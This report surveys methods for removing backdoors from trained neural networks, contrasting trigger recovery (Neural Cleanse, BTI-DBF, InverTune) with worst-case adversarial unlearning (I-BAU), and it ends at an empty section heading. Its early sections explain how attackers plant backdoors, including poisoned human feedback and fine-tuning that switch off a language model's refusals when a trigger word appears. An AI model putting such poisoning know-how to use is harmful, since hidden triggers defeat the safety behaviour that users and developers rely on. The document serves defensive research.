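# Removing neural-network backdoors: training against the worst-case trigger or recovering the trigger first

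## What a backdoor is and what a defender has to work with

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a neural network during training that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, the trigger. On all other inputs the network works normally, so its owner may use it for a long time without noticing the backdoor. A trigger can be a patch of pixels, a phrase, or a transformation such as faintly warping a whole photograph. Attackers usually plant backdoors by data poisoning, which means adding doctored examples to the training data. An attacker who runs the training can also edit the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

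Research on backdoors dates from 2017. Most of it concerns image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list, but language models have received more attention since about 2022. Some defences try to keep poisoned data out of training. Others start with a finished model that its holder has reason to distrust but would rather repair than discard. Nearly 60% of the 183 defence papers that Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *SoK* belong to this second group. This report is about removing a backdoor from a finished model.

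### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used a network that finds traffic signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera and classifies them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. Gu and colleagues took training photographs of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, and changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit". They then trained the network on these altered photographs together with the unaltered ones.

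This works without any change to the network's design. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels, and only the yellow square distinguishes a stop sign labelled "stop" from one labelled "speed limit". To fit both, the network has to detect the square and let it override the rest of the image. In their poisoned sign networks, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans an image for visual features) that became active only when a trigger was present.

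The finished network classified 90.3% of the stop signs that carried the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have found little wrong. A buyer who checked each class separately might have noticed that accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 82.9%, down from 88.3%. The average mostly hides this drop because accuracy on warning signs rose slightly. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This test used only one photograph, so it illustrates the danger but doesn't measure it.

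A language model that writes free text has no list of classes, so the attacker targets a behaviour. Refusal is an obvious target because developers train chat models to turn down harmful requests, and a backdoor can switch that off. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) does this by poisoning reinforcement learning from human feedback, the process that teaches models to refuse. In that process, people compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to imitate their preferences, and the language model trains to score well with the reward model. A malicious annotator writes harmful prompts that end in "SUDO" and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. After training, the attacker can add that word to any prompt and get a harmful answer, while the model still refuses harmful requests without it.

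This was harder than poisoning a classifier. Mislabelling 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to corrupt the reward model, whose accuracy at spotting the harmful answer dropped from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But the attacker had to mislabel around 5% for the backdoor to carry over into the language model.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on example questions and answers, gives the attacker a more direct way to plant a backdoor, because the attacker writes the answers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model. The training data mixed harmless conversations, harmful requests followed by refusals, and an equal number of harmful requests that ended in a three-word Latin-sounding phrase and received a compliant answer.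 The refusals, like the correctly labeled stop signs, leave the phrase as the one feature that predicts whether the model should comply. The fine-tuned model refused harmful requests without the phrase, and it mostly kept refusing when the researchers swapped in a similar phrase.

### Measuring an attack and a defence

The class that the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present is the target label. In the traffic-sign case it is "speed limit". Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, make this precise by treating the trigger as a function $\pi$ that changes an input $x$ only slightly and for which

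$$P\big(f(\pi(x)) = y_t\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where $f$ is the network, $y_t$ the target label and $\varepsilon$ a small number. An experimenter estimates that probability with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger.

For the refusal backdoor, the ASR is the share of triggered harmful requests that the model complies with. Souly and colleagues use "clean accuracy" to mean how reliably the backdoor stays inactive when the trigger is absent, which doesn't measure whether the model can still reason or write. They tested those abilities separately on standard benchmarks and found little change.

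The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered. Rates of 1% and 5% are the most common in the defence literature, according to the 2025 review by Abad and colleagues, though some experiments go up to 20%. For language models, the number of poisoned examples may matter more than the rate. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough, at every size, to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, whereas 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the ASR for a given number of poisoned ones. A large dataset therefore doesn't by itself protect a defender. However, the backdoors planted in the first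 phase of training did not survive the later phases that turn a raw model into an assistant, so the result is better evidence of how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor than of how many backdoors reach users.

A defence has to lower ASR while keeping clean accuracy high, because it is easy to do one by sacrificing the other. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports both measures for a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Poisoned with a white-square trigger, the model had 84.94% clean accuracy and an ASR of 98.28%. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single example has much influence, cut the ASR to 21.77% but also cut clean accuracy to 11.08%, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. Fine-pruning, which deletes neurons and then retrains the network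 briefly, kept clean accuracy at 82.22% but left the ASR at 96.66%. Either method could have looked successful if only its better result had been reported.

Papers fairly often report only one of ASR and clean accuracy. In the 2025 review, about 65% of the defences from AI conferences came with an ASR and about 48% with clean accuracy. For security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%. The review also reran 16 defences. On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in a thousand classes, every defence except Metasift either left a high ASR or drove clean accuracy towards zero. Metasift works on the training data before training starts, so it can't help someone who has only the finished model. A test of that breadth probably can't tune each method as carefully as its inventors would, so the results may somewhat understate how well the defences work. Still, most of the reported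 successes in this field come from much smaller datasets.

Removing a backdoor does not normally bring the ASR down to zero, because a classifier sometimes chooses the target label for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues tested images carrying the trigger on models that had never had a backdoor and measured an ASR of about 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on the hundred-class CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet. An ASR near 10% on CIFAR-10 after a defence is therefore as good a result as a defender can expect.

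Only someone who knows the trigger can compute the ASR. Researchers can because they planted the backdoor themselves. A defender with a suspect model can measure only clean accuracy, and has to rely on other people's experiments for evidence that the removal method works.

### The defender's position

Most papers on removal assume that the defender has the suspect model, including its weights, and can continue training it. Someone who can only send queries to the model can't use these methods. The papers also assume that the defender has a clean set, a small collection of trustworthy, correctly labelled examples, but doesn't have the poisoned training data or know what the trigger looks like, which label it leads to, or whether there is more than one trigger.

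The clean set is too small to train a good model from scratch, or the defender would do that instead. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments by Zeng and colleagues, it held 5,000 images, against 50,000 in the poisoned training set. They also tried 2,500, 500 and 100. How realistic it is to assume a clean set depends on where the examples come from. The 2025 review treats a trusted set of held-out examples as standard, but objects to defences that need clean samples of the original training data, which someone who downloads a model from a public repository will rarely have.

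Continuing to train on the clean set has limited effect on a backdoor, because clean examples contain no trigger and so never contradict what the model learned about it. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a poisoned US sign classifier on clean Swedish signs. The new classifier scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on the same signs with the trigger, while a counterpart whose original training data was not poisoned lost only about 2.5 points when the trigger was added. The earlier layers were left unchanged in that test, which made the backdoor more likely to survive. But Souly and colleagues continued training a whole language model on clean text and also saw the ASR decline only slowly.

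What the defender wants is a model on which the trigger has no effect. Zeng and colleagues write the trigger as a change $\delta$ added to the input and state the goal as

$$f(x + \delta) = f(x).$$

In words, the repaired model should give the same answer with the trigger as without it. A classifier that answered "speed limit" to every picture would satisfy this equation, so the goal must also include keeping $f(x)$ correct. Clean accuracy is reported next to ASR for the same reason.

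### One input or every input

The change $\delta$ resembles the alteration in an adversarial example, an input changed slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a network misclassifies it. Adversarial examples exist even for networks nobody has tampered with. An attacker normally computes the alteration for one particular input by following the network's gradients (the directions in which small changes to the input raise the network's error most quickly), so an alteration fitted to one photograph of a stop sign need not work on another.

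A trigger has to meet a stricter condition. The attacker chooses it in advance to use on any input, so the same $\delta$ must fool the model on every $x$, or nearly every one. Such a change is called a universal perturbation. If a defender searches for the trigger by fitting a separate $\delta$ to each clean image, the search can find changes that fool any ordinary network through weaknesses unrelated to a backdoor. Requiring one $\delta$ for the whole clean set brings the search much closer to what the attacker planted.

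Backdoors and universal perturbations don't correspond exactly. Honestly trained networks can have universal perturbations too, which Gu and colleagues regard as bugs rather than faults planted on purpose. And some backdoor attacks do not use a fixed pattern. WaNet warps the image, and Input-Aware produces a different pattern for each input, so no single $\delta$ describes either attack.

### Unlearning and the two routes to it

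If the defender knew the trigger, the repair would be fairly simple. The defender would add the trigger to images from the clean set, keep the correct labels, and continue training until the model answered correctly despite the trigger. This is called unlearning. It reverses the poisoning step by labeling stop signs that carry a yellow square as "stop" instead of the attacker's "speed limit".

But the defender doesn't know the trigger, so they have to find something to put on the images. One option is to recover the trigger first. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, works backwards from the model's behaviour to a pattern that sets off the backdoor, then makes the model unlearn that pattern. The other option, which Zeng and colleagues use, is worst-case training. The defender repeatedly searches for the perturbation that currently harms the model's performance most and trains the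 model to withstand it, whether or not it resembles the attacker's trigger.

Recovering the trigger gives the defender something to inspect and a narrow target to train against, but removal then depends on the recovered pattern being close enough to the real one. Worst-case training avoids that dependence, but the model has to become robust to many perturbations that no attacker planted, which may make it worse at its normal task. The question is whether skipping the reconstruction removes backdoors better, and if so, for which attacks and models.

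## Recovering the trigger and then unlearning it

A defender can search a model for an unknown trigger because a backdoor reduces how much an input must change to get the attacker's label. Getting a normal classifier to label every photograph as a speed limit sign takes a large change to each one, while a classifier with the yellow-square backdoor needs only one small square. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how much of an image has to change before the model assigns every input to a given label. It repeats this for each label, and a label that needs unusually little change is probably the attacker's target.

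### How Neural Cleanse works

Wang and colleagues write the expected difference between labels as

$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_{\forall \to i},$$

where $|T_t|$ is the size of the attacker's trigger for the target label $t$, and $\delta_{\forall \to i}$ is the smallest change that makes the model assign every input to label $i$. The left-hand inequality follows from what a trigger does: if the trigger sends every input to $t$, the smallest change that does so can't be larger than the trigger. The right-hand inequality is an assumption. It relies on attackers keeping their triggers small to avoid notice, and on most labels having no trigger at all.

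The search describes a candidate trigger with a pattern $\Delta$, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The mask sets how strongly the pattern covers the picture at that point, so the stamped image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot \Delta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For each label $y$, an optimiser then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

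$$\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y, f(x')\big) + \lambda \,\|m\|_1 .$$

The first term is small when the model $f$ assigns the stamped images to $y$. The second adds up the entries of the mask, which roughly counts the pixels it covers. Without that penalty, the optimiser could cover every image with a complete speed-limit sign, which would not be evidence of a backdoor. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that $f$ assigns more than 99% of the clean images $X$ to $y$ once they are stamped. All the images share one mask and one pattern, so the result is a universal perturbation.

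This gives one mask per label, and the defender compares their sizes. If $s_i = \|m_i\|_1$ is the size of the mask for label $i$, its anomaly index is

$$a_i = \frac{|s_i - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}},$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes follow a bell curve. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Suppose the median size is 60 pixels and the MAD is 10. A label with a mask of 12 pixels has an index of about 3.2, so the defender flags it, while a mask of 40 pixels would pass. Medians suit this purpose because one or two tiny masks hardly move them.

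To repair the model, Wang and colleagues take a clean sample equal to 10% of the original training data, stamp the recovered trigger on 20% of that sample, keep the correct labels, and train for one pass through the sample. This brought the ASR below 7% in all six models they tested. When they ran the same training without stamping any images, the ASR stayed above 93% in the four models with BadNets-style poisoning, so the reduction in those models depended on the stamped images.

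The other two models came from the Trojan Attack, an earlier method that designs a trigger to excite particular neurons and then retrains the model around them. Training these models on clean images alone cut the ASR to 10.91% and 0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a backdoor depends on a few finely tuned neurons, which a little ordinary training resets. Whether or not that explanation is right, these two models are weak evidence that recovering the trigger helps.

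The recovered trigger is rarely an exact copy of the attacker's. In the four BadNets-style models, the attacker's trigger was a white square in a corner of the image. The search found the right location, but its pattern was smaller and, on colour images, included many pixels that weren't white. For one face classifier, the true square covered 576 pixels and the recovered mask had a size of about 171. The model may never have learned the square's exact shape and colour, and the search's size penalty removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need. The mismatch was worse on the Trojan Attack models. In one, the recovered mask had a size of about 311, against 3,481 for the original, and sat in a different part of the image. It was an alternative trigger, a pattern unlike the attacker's that still activates the backdoor.

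### Starting from the features the model needs

Several later methods keep the search over masks and patterns and try to make it more reliable or reduce the computation it needs. *TABOR* (2019) adds further penalty terms to the loss to steer the optimiser towards plausible triggers, and a measure of trigger quality to cut false alarms. These changes respond to a test in which Neural Cleanse "almost completely fails" when the size, shape and location of the trigger vary. Wang and colleagues had tried triangles and checkerboards on traffic signs and reported no trouble. Neural Cleanse is sensitive to its settings, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two papers. DeepInspect, also from 2019, trains an additional network to generate candidate triggers for the labels instead of running a separate search for each one.

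Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) made a larger change in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*. ("Trigger inversion" means recovering a trigger.) The defender has clean examples but knows nothing about the trigger, so their method, BTI-DBF, first identifies the internal features the model uses for its normal task and attributes the rest to the backdoor.

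The method treats the network as two parts, $f = h \circ g$. The early layers $g$ turn an image into a set of features, and the final layers $h$ turn the features into a label. A mask $m$ now selects features instead of pixels, and the defender chooses it to minimise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} L\big(h(g(x)\odot m),\, y\big) - L\big(h(g(x)\odot (1-m)),\, y\big),$$

where $L$ is the classification loss. The features that the mask keeps should be enough to classify clean images correctly, and the features it leaves out should give wrong answers.

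Next, the defender trains a generator $G$, a network that takes a clean image and returns an altered one. Its objective is

$$\min_{G} \sum_{x} \big\|(g(x)-g(G(x)))\odot m\big\| - \big\|(g(x)-g(G(x)))\odot(1-m)\big\|,$$

subject to a limit on how far $G(x)$ may move from $x$. In other words, the altered image should look the same to the model in its normal features and as different as possible in the remaining ones. Nothing here requires the trigger to be a patch, and nothing mentions a target label, so there is no scan over labels. The repair step then trains the model to classify both $x$ and $G(x)$ correctly, with an extra term that pulls their features together.

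Xu and colleagues checked whether the recovered triggers led to the right label. For each attack, they trained ten CIFAR-10 models with different targets and ran each recovery method five times per model. Neural Cleanse found the target in every run against BadNets. It succeeded in only 16% of runs against WaNet and BppAttack, which hides its trigger in a reduction of the image's colours, and in 18% against Input-Aware. Guessing would give 10%. BTI-DBF was right in 98% of runs against BppAttack and in all runs against the others. Without its feature mask, its success rate fell to between 22% and 68%, which suggests that separating the features first accounts for much of the gain. Xu and colleagues invented BTI-DBF, and nearly all such comparisons are likewise run by a method's inventors.

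However, the feature mask's objective does not limit how much of the network the mask may keep. *BAN* (2024) points out that the optimiser can therefore lower the loss by raising every entry towards one. With a mask of all ones, the network classifies clean images well, and the other term gets only blank features, which the final layers will classify badly anyway. The mask then appears to meet both goals without separating anything. The generator in the next step would have no backdoor features to target and would do best to leave the image's features unchanged. *BAN* proposes replacing the first step with a constrained version and reports that this repairs the method.

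### InverTune and image-text models

Scanning every label is impossible when a model has no fixed list of labels. OpenAI's CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce points in a shared space. To classify an image, the user writes a caption for each possible class and picks the one closest to the image. An attacker can make images with a trigger land near any caption.

Sun, Li and colleagues, in *InverTune*, presented at a security conference in 2026, find the target label first and then recover the trigger for that label only. The defender computes a universal perturbation that pushes images away from their correct captions, without specifying where they should end up. In a model with a backdoor, the easiest wrong answer tends to be the attacker's target. The defender therefore compares how often the model predicts each class with and without the perturbation and picks

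$$y_t = \arg\max_y \big(P_{\text{adv}}(y) - P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big).$$

Sun and colleagues planted backdoors that targeted "mushroom" and used the thousand ImageNet classes as captions. For BadCLIP, an attack designed for this kind of model, the perturbation raised the share of images classified as "mushroom" by 97 percentage points. The next-largest rise was 2 points, for "agaric", a type of mushroom. The signal was weaker for other attacks. For WaNet, the share rose by 26.4 points for "mushroom" and 26.0 for "agaric", so the method only narrowly identified the correct target.

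The perturbation points to the label, but it isn't a good substitute for the trigger. When Sun and colleagues plotted the image features, the perturbed images and the triggered images formed separate clusters, although both ended up matched to the mushroom caption. So the next step is a search for a mask and a pattern, stamped on images as in Neural Cleanse, with the loss

$$5\,L_{\text{align}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{emb}} + L_{\text{sim}} + 0.01\,\|m\|_1 .$$

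$L_{\text{align}}$ is small when stamped images are close to the target caption and far from the other captions. $L_{\text{emb}}$ penalises large changes in the image's features, $L_{\text{sim}}$ penalises visible differences from the original picture, and the last term keeps the mask small.

The repair differs from the unlearning in Neural Cleanse. The defender runs clean and stamped images through the model and compares the average activations, the internal numbers the network computes, layer by layer. Layers whose relative change is more than one standard deviation above the mean count as affected. A clustering algorithm splits the neurons in those layers into two groups, and the defender trains only the group that reacts more strongly to the stamp, so that these neurons behave the same with and without it. During training, a penalty keeps the match between images and captions close to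 what it was before. When Sun and colleagues set the penalty's weight to zero, clean accuracy fell to 0.12%. With the penalty, the ASR ended at about 2% or lower in all six attacks. The whole procedure took about two hours on one graphics card and used 50,000 clean images, of which the repair step needed only 64.

To test whether reconstructing the trigger was worthwhile, they also repaired the model with the universal perturbation from the first step. This left an average ASR of 53%, against 0.13% with the recovered trigger. That is good evidence that the content of the stamp matters. It is weaker evidence against worst-case training, because the defender did not search for a new perturbation as the model changed.

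### The case for having the trigger in hand

Wang and colleagues recommend that a cautious defender inspect the recovered mask and pattern as an image when the outlier rule is inconclusive. They did so for a traffic-sign model with backdoors on many labels and found that the recovered patterns resembled the planted ones. The search also identifies the target label, so the owner of a sign classifier learns, for example, to watch for false "speed limit" answers. The owner can then decide whether to discard or repair the model.

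The recovered trigger also lets the owner filter out triggered inputs before repairing the model. Wang and colleagues built a filter that checks the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most strongly to the recovered trigger, and rejects inputs that activate them unusually strongly. At a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of clean images, the filter missed less than 1.63% of triggered images in the BadNets-style models. It missed 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan Attack models, where the recovered trigger was a poorer match.

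The other main argument is that a narrow repair should do less harm. Training against one known pattern mostly counters the link between that pattern and the target label, and *InverTune* narrows the change further by updating only the affected neurons. Repairing a label or model that has no backdoor also seems to do little harm. When Wang and colleagues patched labels they had wrongly flagged, accuracy fell by less than 1%. Sun and colleagues ran their method on a CLIP model with no backdoor. The "target" the method picked varied between runs, the recovered triggers almost never worked, and clean accuracy fell from 59.69% to about 59%.

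This case is strongest when the recovered trigger looks like something a person would plant. A flagged label doesn't prove tampering, because honestly trained networks also have classes that inputs are easily pushed into. On a face classifier with 1,283 people, Neural Cleanse flagged the true target and 23 other labels. Wang and colleagues reply that those labels really are more vulnerable, so the warning is still useful. That is fair, but accusing a supplier of tampering would take more evidence.

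### What has to be true for recovery to work

Wang and colleagues assume that most labels have no backdoor. Zeng and colleagues consider this the main limitation of the whole approach, since their own setting lets an attacker target many classes. The outlier rule fails because small masks become less unusual as more labels have backdoors, and if every label has one, there are no clean labels to compare against. With 43 traffic-sign classes, detection became very difficult once more than eight had backdoors.

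The search itself still works in that situation. Wang and colleagues recovered the correct trigger for every affected label, and when all 43 labels had backdoors, they unlearned all 43 recovered triggers and reduced the average ASR to 2.83%. The objection is therefore correct about detection but too strong about removal, because a defender can skip the outlier rule and patch every label, although this loses some of the advantage of a targeted repair.

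The outlier rule also fails when the trigger is large, because its mask is no longer smaller than those of the other labels. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, this happened once the square grew beyond 14 by 14, about a fifth of the image. The limit depends on how much of an image must change for the model to assign it one of the other labels. Neural Cleanse could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image for a face classifier with 1,283 people, but up to 18% for handwritten digits, which have ten classes. Wang and colleagues note that people can see a large trigger more easily, but a faint blend or a slight warp can cover the whole image and still be hard to see.

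The search can only recover a trigger that it can represent. A mask and a pattern can describe a sticker but not the triggers of WaNet or Input-Aware, so for these attacks the search fails before the defender compares trigger sizes. This probably explains Neural Cleanse's low success rates on them. BTI-DBF avoids the restriction by using a generator, but it can still recover the wrong trigger. *REFINE* (2025) reports that BTI-DBF reproduced a BadNets trigger well, but that the pattern it recovered for Blended, an attack that overlays a faint image on the whole picture, looked very different from the real one.

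Xu and colleagues had found BTI-DBF to be the most accurate of six methods on Blended. They compared the model's internal features, whereas *REFINE* compared the visible patterns, so both findings may be right. *REFINE* also used the recovered trigger to clean incoming images, which probably requires a closer match than retraining does. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, an attacker who knew their method made the trigger harder to recover. The recovered version set off the backdoor only 63.51% of the time, but the repair still reduced the attack success rate almost to zero.

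Some repairs depend much more on how closely the recovered trigger matches the attacker's. Wang and colleagues also tried deleting the neurons that responded to the recovered trigger. On a Trojan Attack model, this cut the ASR of the recovered trigger to 10.1% but left that of the attacker's trigger at 87.3%. A defender who tested only the recovered trigger would have thought the repair had mostly worked.

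BTI-DBF has to separate backdoor features from those of the normal task. In an entangled attack, the two overlap (papers describe such attacks as having low orthogonality), so any mask either keeps part of the backdoor or discards something the model needs. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, argue that this limits BTI-DBF and any defence that uses its recovered triggers. Xu and colleagues had tested BTI-DBF against two attacks meant to blur the separation, and it held up against both. But those tests used one small dataset, and the two attacks don't cover every way of entangling features, so the results don't rule out the limitation.

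*InverTune* chooses one target label before it searches for the trigger, so a wrong choice can weaken the repair. Sun and colleagues tested this on the BadCLIP model by giving the later steps wrong labels. The repair worked almost as well with "agaric" as with the correct label, "mushroom", but the ASR stayed at 49% with the third-ranked class, "maillot", and at 79% with the unrelated label "bee". The method also failed to identify the target when the attacker poisoned only 0.01% of the data, though this matters less because the backdoor then worked on only 1.3% of triggered images.

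The basic search looks for one trigger per label that works on every input. If two triggers lead to the same label, the optimiser usually finds only one of them. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target label, and one round of recovery and unlearning removed only one. Three rounds reduced the attack success rate of all nine to below 5%. A trigger that works only on some classes of input, such as stop signs but not yield signs, requires a separate search for every pair of source and target labels. This multiplies the computation by the number of labels, though Wang and colleagues think a divide-and-conquer search could reduce it.

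Even the basic search gets slow as the number of labels grows. For the 1,283-person classifier, it took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total. For the largest models that Wang and colleagues considered, a full scan could take 17 days. They cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping every search early, then finishing only those for the 100 most suspicious labels and a random comparison group. *UNICORN* (2023) handles a wider range of triggers but also searches every label. BTI-DBF took about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10, less than a twentieth of *UNICORN*'s time, and its advantage grows with the number of classes.

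Even an accurately recovered trigger can become outdated, because the defender recovers it from the model before the repair and unlearning then changes the model. Xu and colleagues compared recovering the trigger once with alternating between recovery and unlearning. On CIFAR-10, a single round left the ASR at 21.54% for BadNets and 42.31% for BppAttack, while alternating reduced it to 1.36% and 5.02%. Zeng and colleagues had already criticised earlier recovery methods for this, arguing that finding the trigger and updating the weights depend on each other and should be solved together.

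## Training against the worst-case trigger

Zeng and colleagues combine the two problems into a single optimisation problem, which is to find the weights that perform best against the most damaging trigger of a limited size. Their method, Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU), adapts adversarial training, the usual defence against adversarial examples. In adversarial training, the defender keeps recomputing damaging inputs as the network changes and trains the network to classify them correctly.

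### The minimax problem

Let $f_\theta$ be the network with weights $\theta$, and suppose the clean set holds $n$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$. The defender solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C_\delta} H(\delta,\theta), \qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

$L$ is the classification loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. $H$ is the average loss when every image carries the perturbation $\delta$. The inner problem is to find the $\delta$ that maximizes this average with the weights fixed, and the outer problem is to change the weights to minimize the resulting loss. The perturbation budget $C_\delta$ caps the size of $\delta$, which I-BAU measures as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

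All the images share one perturbation, as they would share a trigger, whereas ordinary adversarial training computes a separate one for each image.

The defender doesn't know the target label, so the inner problem uses an untargeted loss. This loss rises whenever the network moves away from the correct label, whichever label it predicts instead. In a backdoored network, the trigger raises the loss efficiently because it changes the prediction on nearly every image at once. A search that maximizes the loss should therefore move towards the backdoor, even without the target label.

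Using an untargeted loss removes the need to scan over labels or assume that most labels have no backdoor. It also covers the all-to-all attack, in which a single trigger moves every image into the class after its own. The untargeted loss is high on every image that carries this trigger, whereas a search for a pattern that sends all images to "speed limit" fits poorly because the trigger sends only one class there.

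Averaging the loss over the clean set has drawbacks too. Images that already belong to the target class add little to it, because the trigger leaves them correctly classified. Zhu and colleagues' basic method leaves those images out of the inner problem, which requires knowing the target, and they then extend it to unknown targets. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, also has no upper limit, so one badly misclassified image can dominate the average. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) caps each image's loss so that the search has to fool many images, while Zeng and colleagues use the plain average.

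An untargeted search can also find universal perturbations in honestly trained networks, so a high worst-case loss is not evidence of tampering. Shafahi and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an honestly trained CIFAR-10 classifier from 95.2% to about 13% with a single perturbation, applied to every image, that changed each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 levels.

If the defender could bring the worst-case loss close to zero, the model would withstand every trigger within the budget on the clean set. Zeng and colleagues count this as an advantage because it lets the defender measure how robust the repaired model is. But the defender only knows the loss at the perturbation the search found, and a better search might find a more damaging one.

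### A model with three weights

A very small model makes it easier to see what the minimax problem changes, and how much depends on the budget. Suppose a model computes the score

$$w\cdot x = w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3$$

and answers "positive" when the score is above zero. The clean set contains negative inputs at $(-1,0,0)$. A clean model with weights $(1,0,0)$ gives them a score of $-1$, which is correct. Poisoned training has produced the weights $(1,2,1.5)$ instead. These also give $-1$ on clean inputs, whose second and third entries are zero. The attacker's trigger adds $(0,1,0)$, which raises the score by 2 to $+1$ and flips the answer.

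Suppose a defender recovers this trigger exactly, adds it to the clean inputs, keeps the label "negative", and trains until the second weight is zero. The third weight doesn't change, because the third entry of every training input is zero. If we assume for simplicity that the first weight stays at 1, the repaired model is $(1,0,1.5)$. The attacker's trigger no longer has any effect, so the ASR is zero. But $(0,0,1)$ still works as an alternative trigger, because adding it to a clean input gives a score of $-1+1.5=+0.5$, which is an error.

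Worst-case training starts from the same poisoned weights. For a linear score, the most damaging perturbation of length $C$ points in the same direction as $w$ and raises the score by $C\|w\|$. Here

$$\|w\|=\sqrt{1^2+2^2+1.5^2}\approx 2.69 .$$

With a budget of 0.5, the search raises the score by about 1.35, from $-1$ to $+0.35$, and so finds an error. The perturbation is roughly $(0.19,\,0.37,\,0.28)$. It doesn't resemble the attacker's trigger, but its entries are positive in the positions of both extra weights, so training against it lowers both at once. With the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{\text{score}})$ and a step size of 1, a single update changes the weights to $(1.48,\,1.78,\,1.34)$, which shrinks both extra weights by 11%.

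If the first weight stays at 1, the worst-case score is

$$-1+0.5\sqrt{1+w_2^2+w_3^2},$$

which is lowest when $w_2$ and $w_3$ are both zero. Minimising the worst-case loss therefore removes both patterns, although the defender never recovered either of them.

The defender has to keep training after the errors stop. After that single update, the worst perturbation within the budget raises the score by only 1.34, too little to flip an input that now scores $-1.48$. But the attacker's trigger is twice as long as the budget allows, and it still flips the input, since $-1.48+1.78=+0.30$. In this example, a second update is enough to stop the trigger.

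With a budget of 0.3, the search finds no error even in the untouched poisoned model, because $0.3\times 2.69\approx 0.81$ is less than 1. The logistic loss is never zero, so further training would still shrink the extra weights, but only by about 5% in the first update. A defender who checked only for errors would conclude the model had no backdoor.

A budget above 1 causes the opposite problem. With a budget of 1.2, the perturbation $(1.2,0,0)$ moves the score of the clean model $(1,0,0)$ from $-1$ to $+0.2$, so even the clean model fails. No choice of weights can withstand every perturbation of that size, and the worst-case loss is then lowest when all three weights are zero and the model gives every input the same score.

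A recovery pipeline would also find the alternative trigger if the defender ran it again. On the repaired model $(1,0,1.5)$, a search that penalises size, as Neural Cleanse does, would find a change of just over 0.67 to the third entry, the smallest single change that flips the answer. A second round of unlearning would then remove the third weight. The weakness in this example comes from recovering a trigger only once, and repetition fixes it, so the example by itself does not favour worst-case training over a repeated pipeline.

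Zeng and colleagues tested budgets of 0.5, 5, 10 and 20 on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. They also tested a version whose only limit was that pixel values had to stay valid. The attacker's trigger had a length of 8.739. The budgets larger than the trigger removed the backdoor, and large budgets did not noticeably reduce clean accuracy. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend a generous budget and use 10 in their main experiments.

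This seems to conflict with the example, where a large budget ruins the model. The search probably doesn't reach the most damaging perturbation that a large budget permits, because it starts from zero and takes a limited number of steps. The choice of dataset also helps explain the result. Zeng and colleagues found that further training hardly affects accuracy on GTSRB but usually lowers it on CIFAR-10, so the same test on CIFAR-10 might have shown a larger drop in accuracy.

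Zhu and colleagues look for perturbations that make the backdoored model predict the attacker's target, while a clean model would still give the correct label. In the three-weight example, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ meet both conditions, and $(1.2,0,0)$ fails because it also fools the clean model. The defender has no clean model, so Zhu and colleagues use the model under repair as their current estimate of one. They generate perturbations that meet both conditions under that estimate, update the weights, and repeat. They also add the ordinary loss on clean images to the objective, so that accuracy doesn't depend on the worst-case term alone.

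### Is recovering a trigger a special case?

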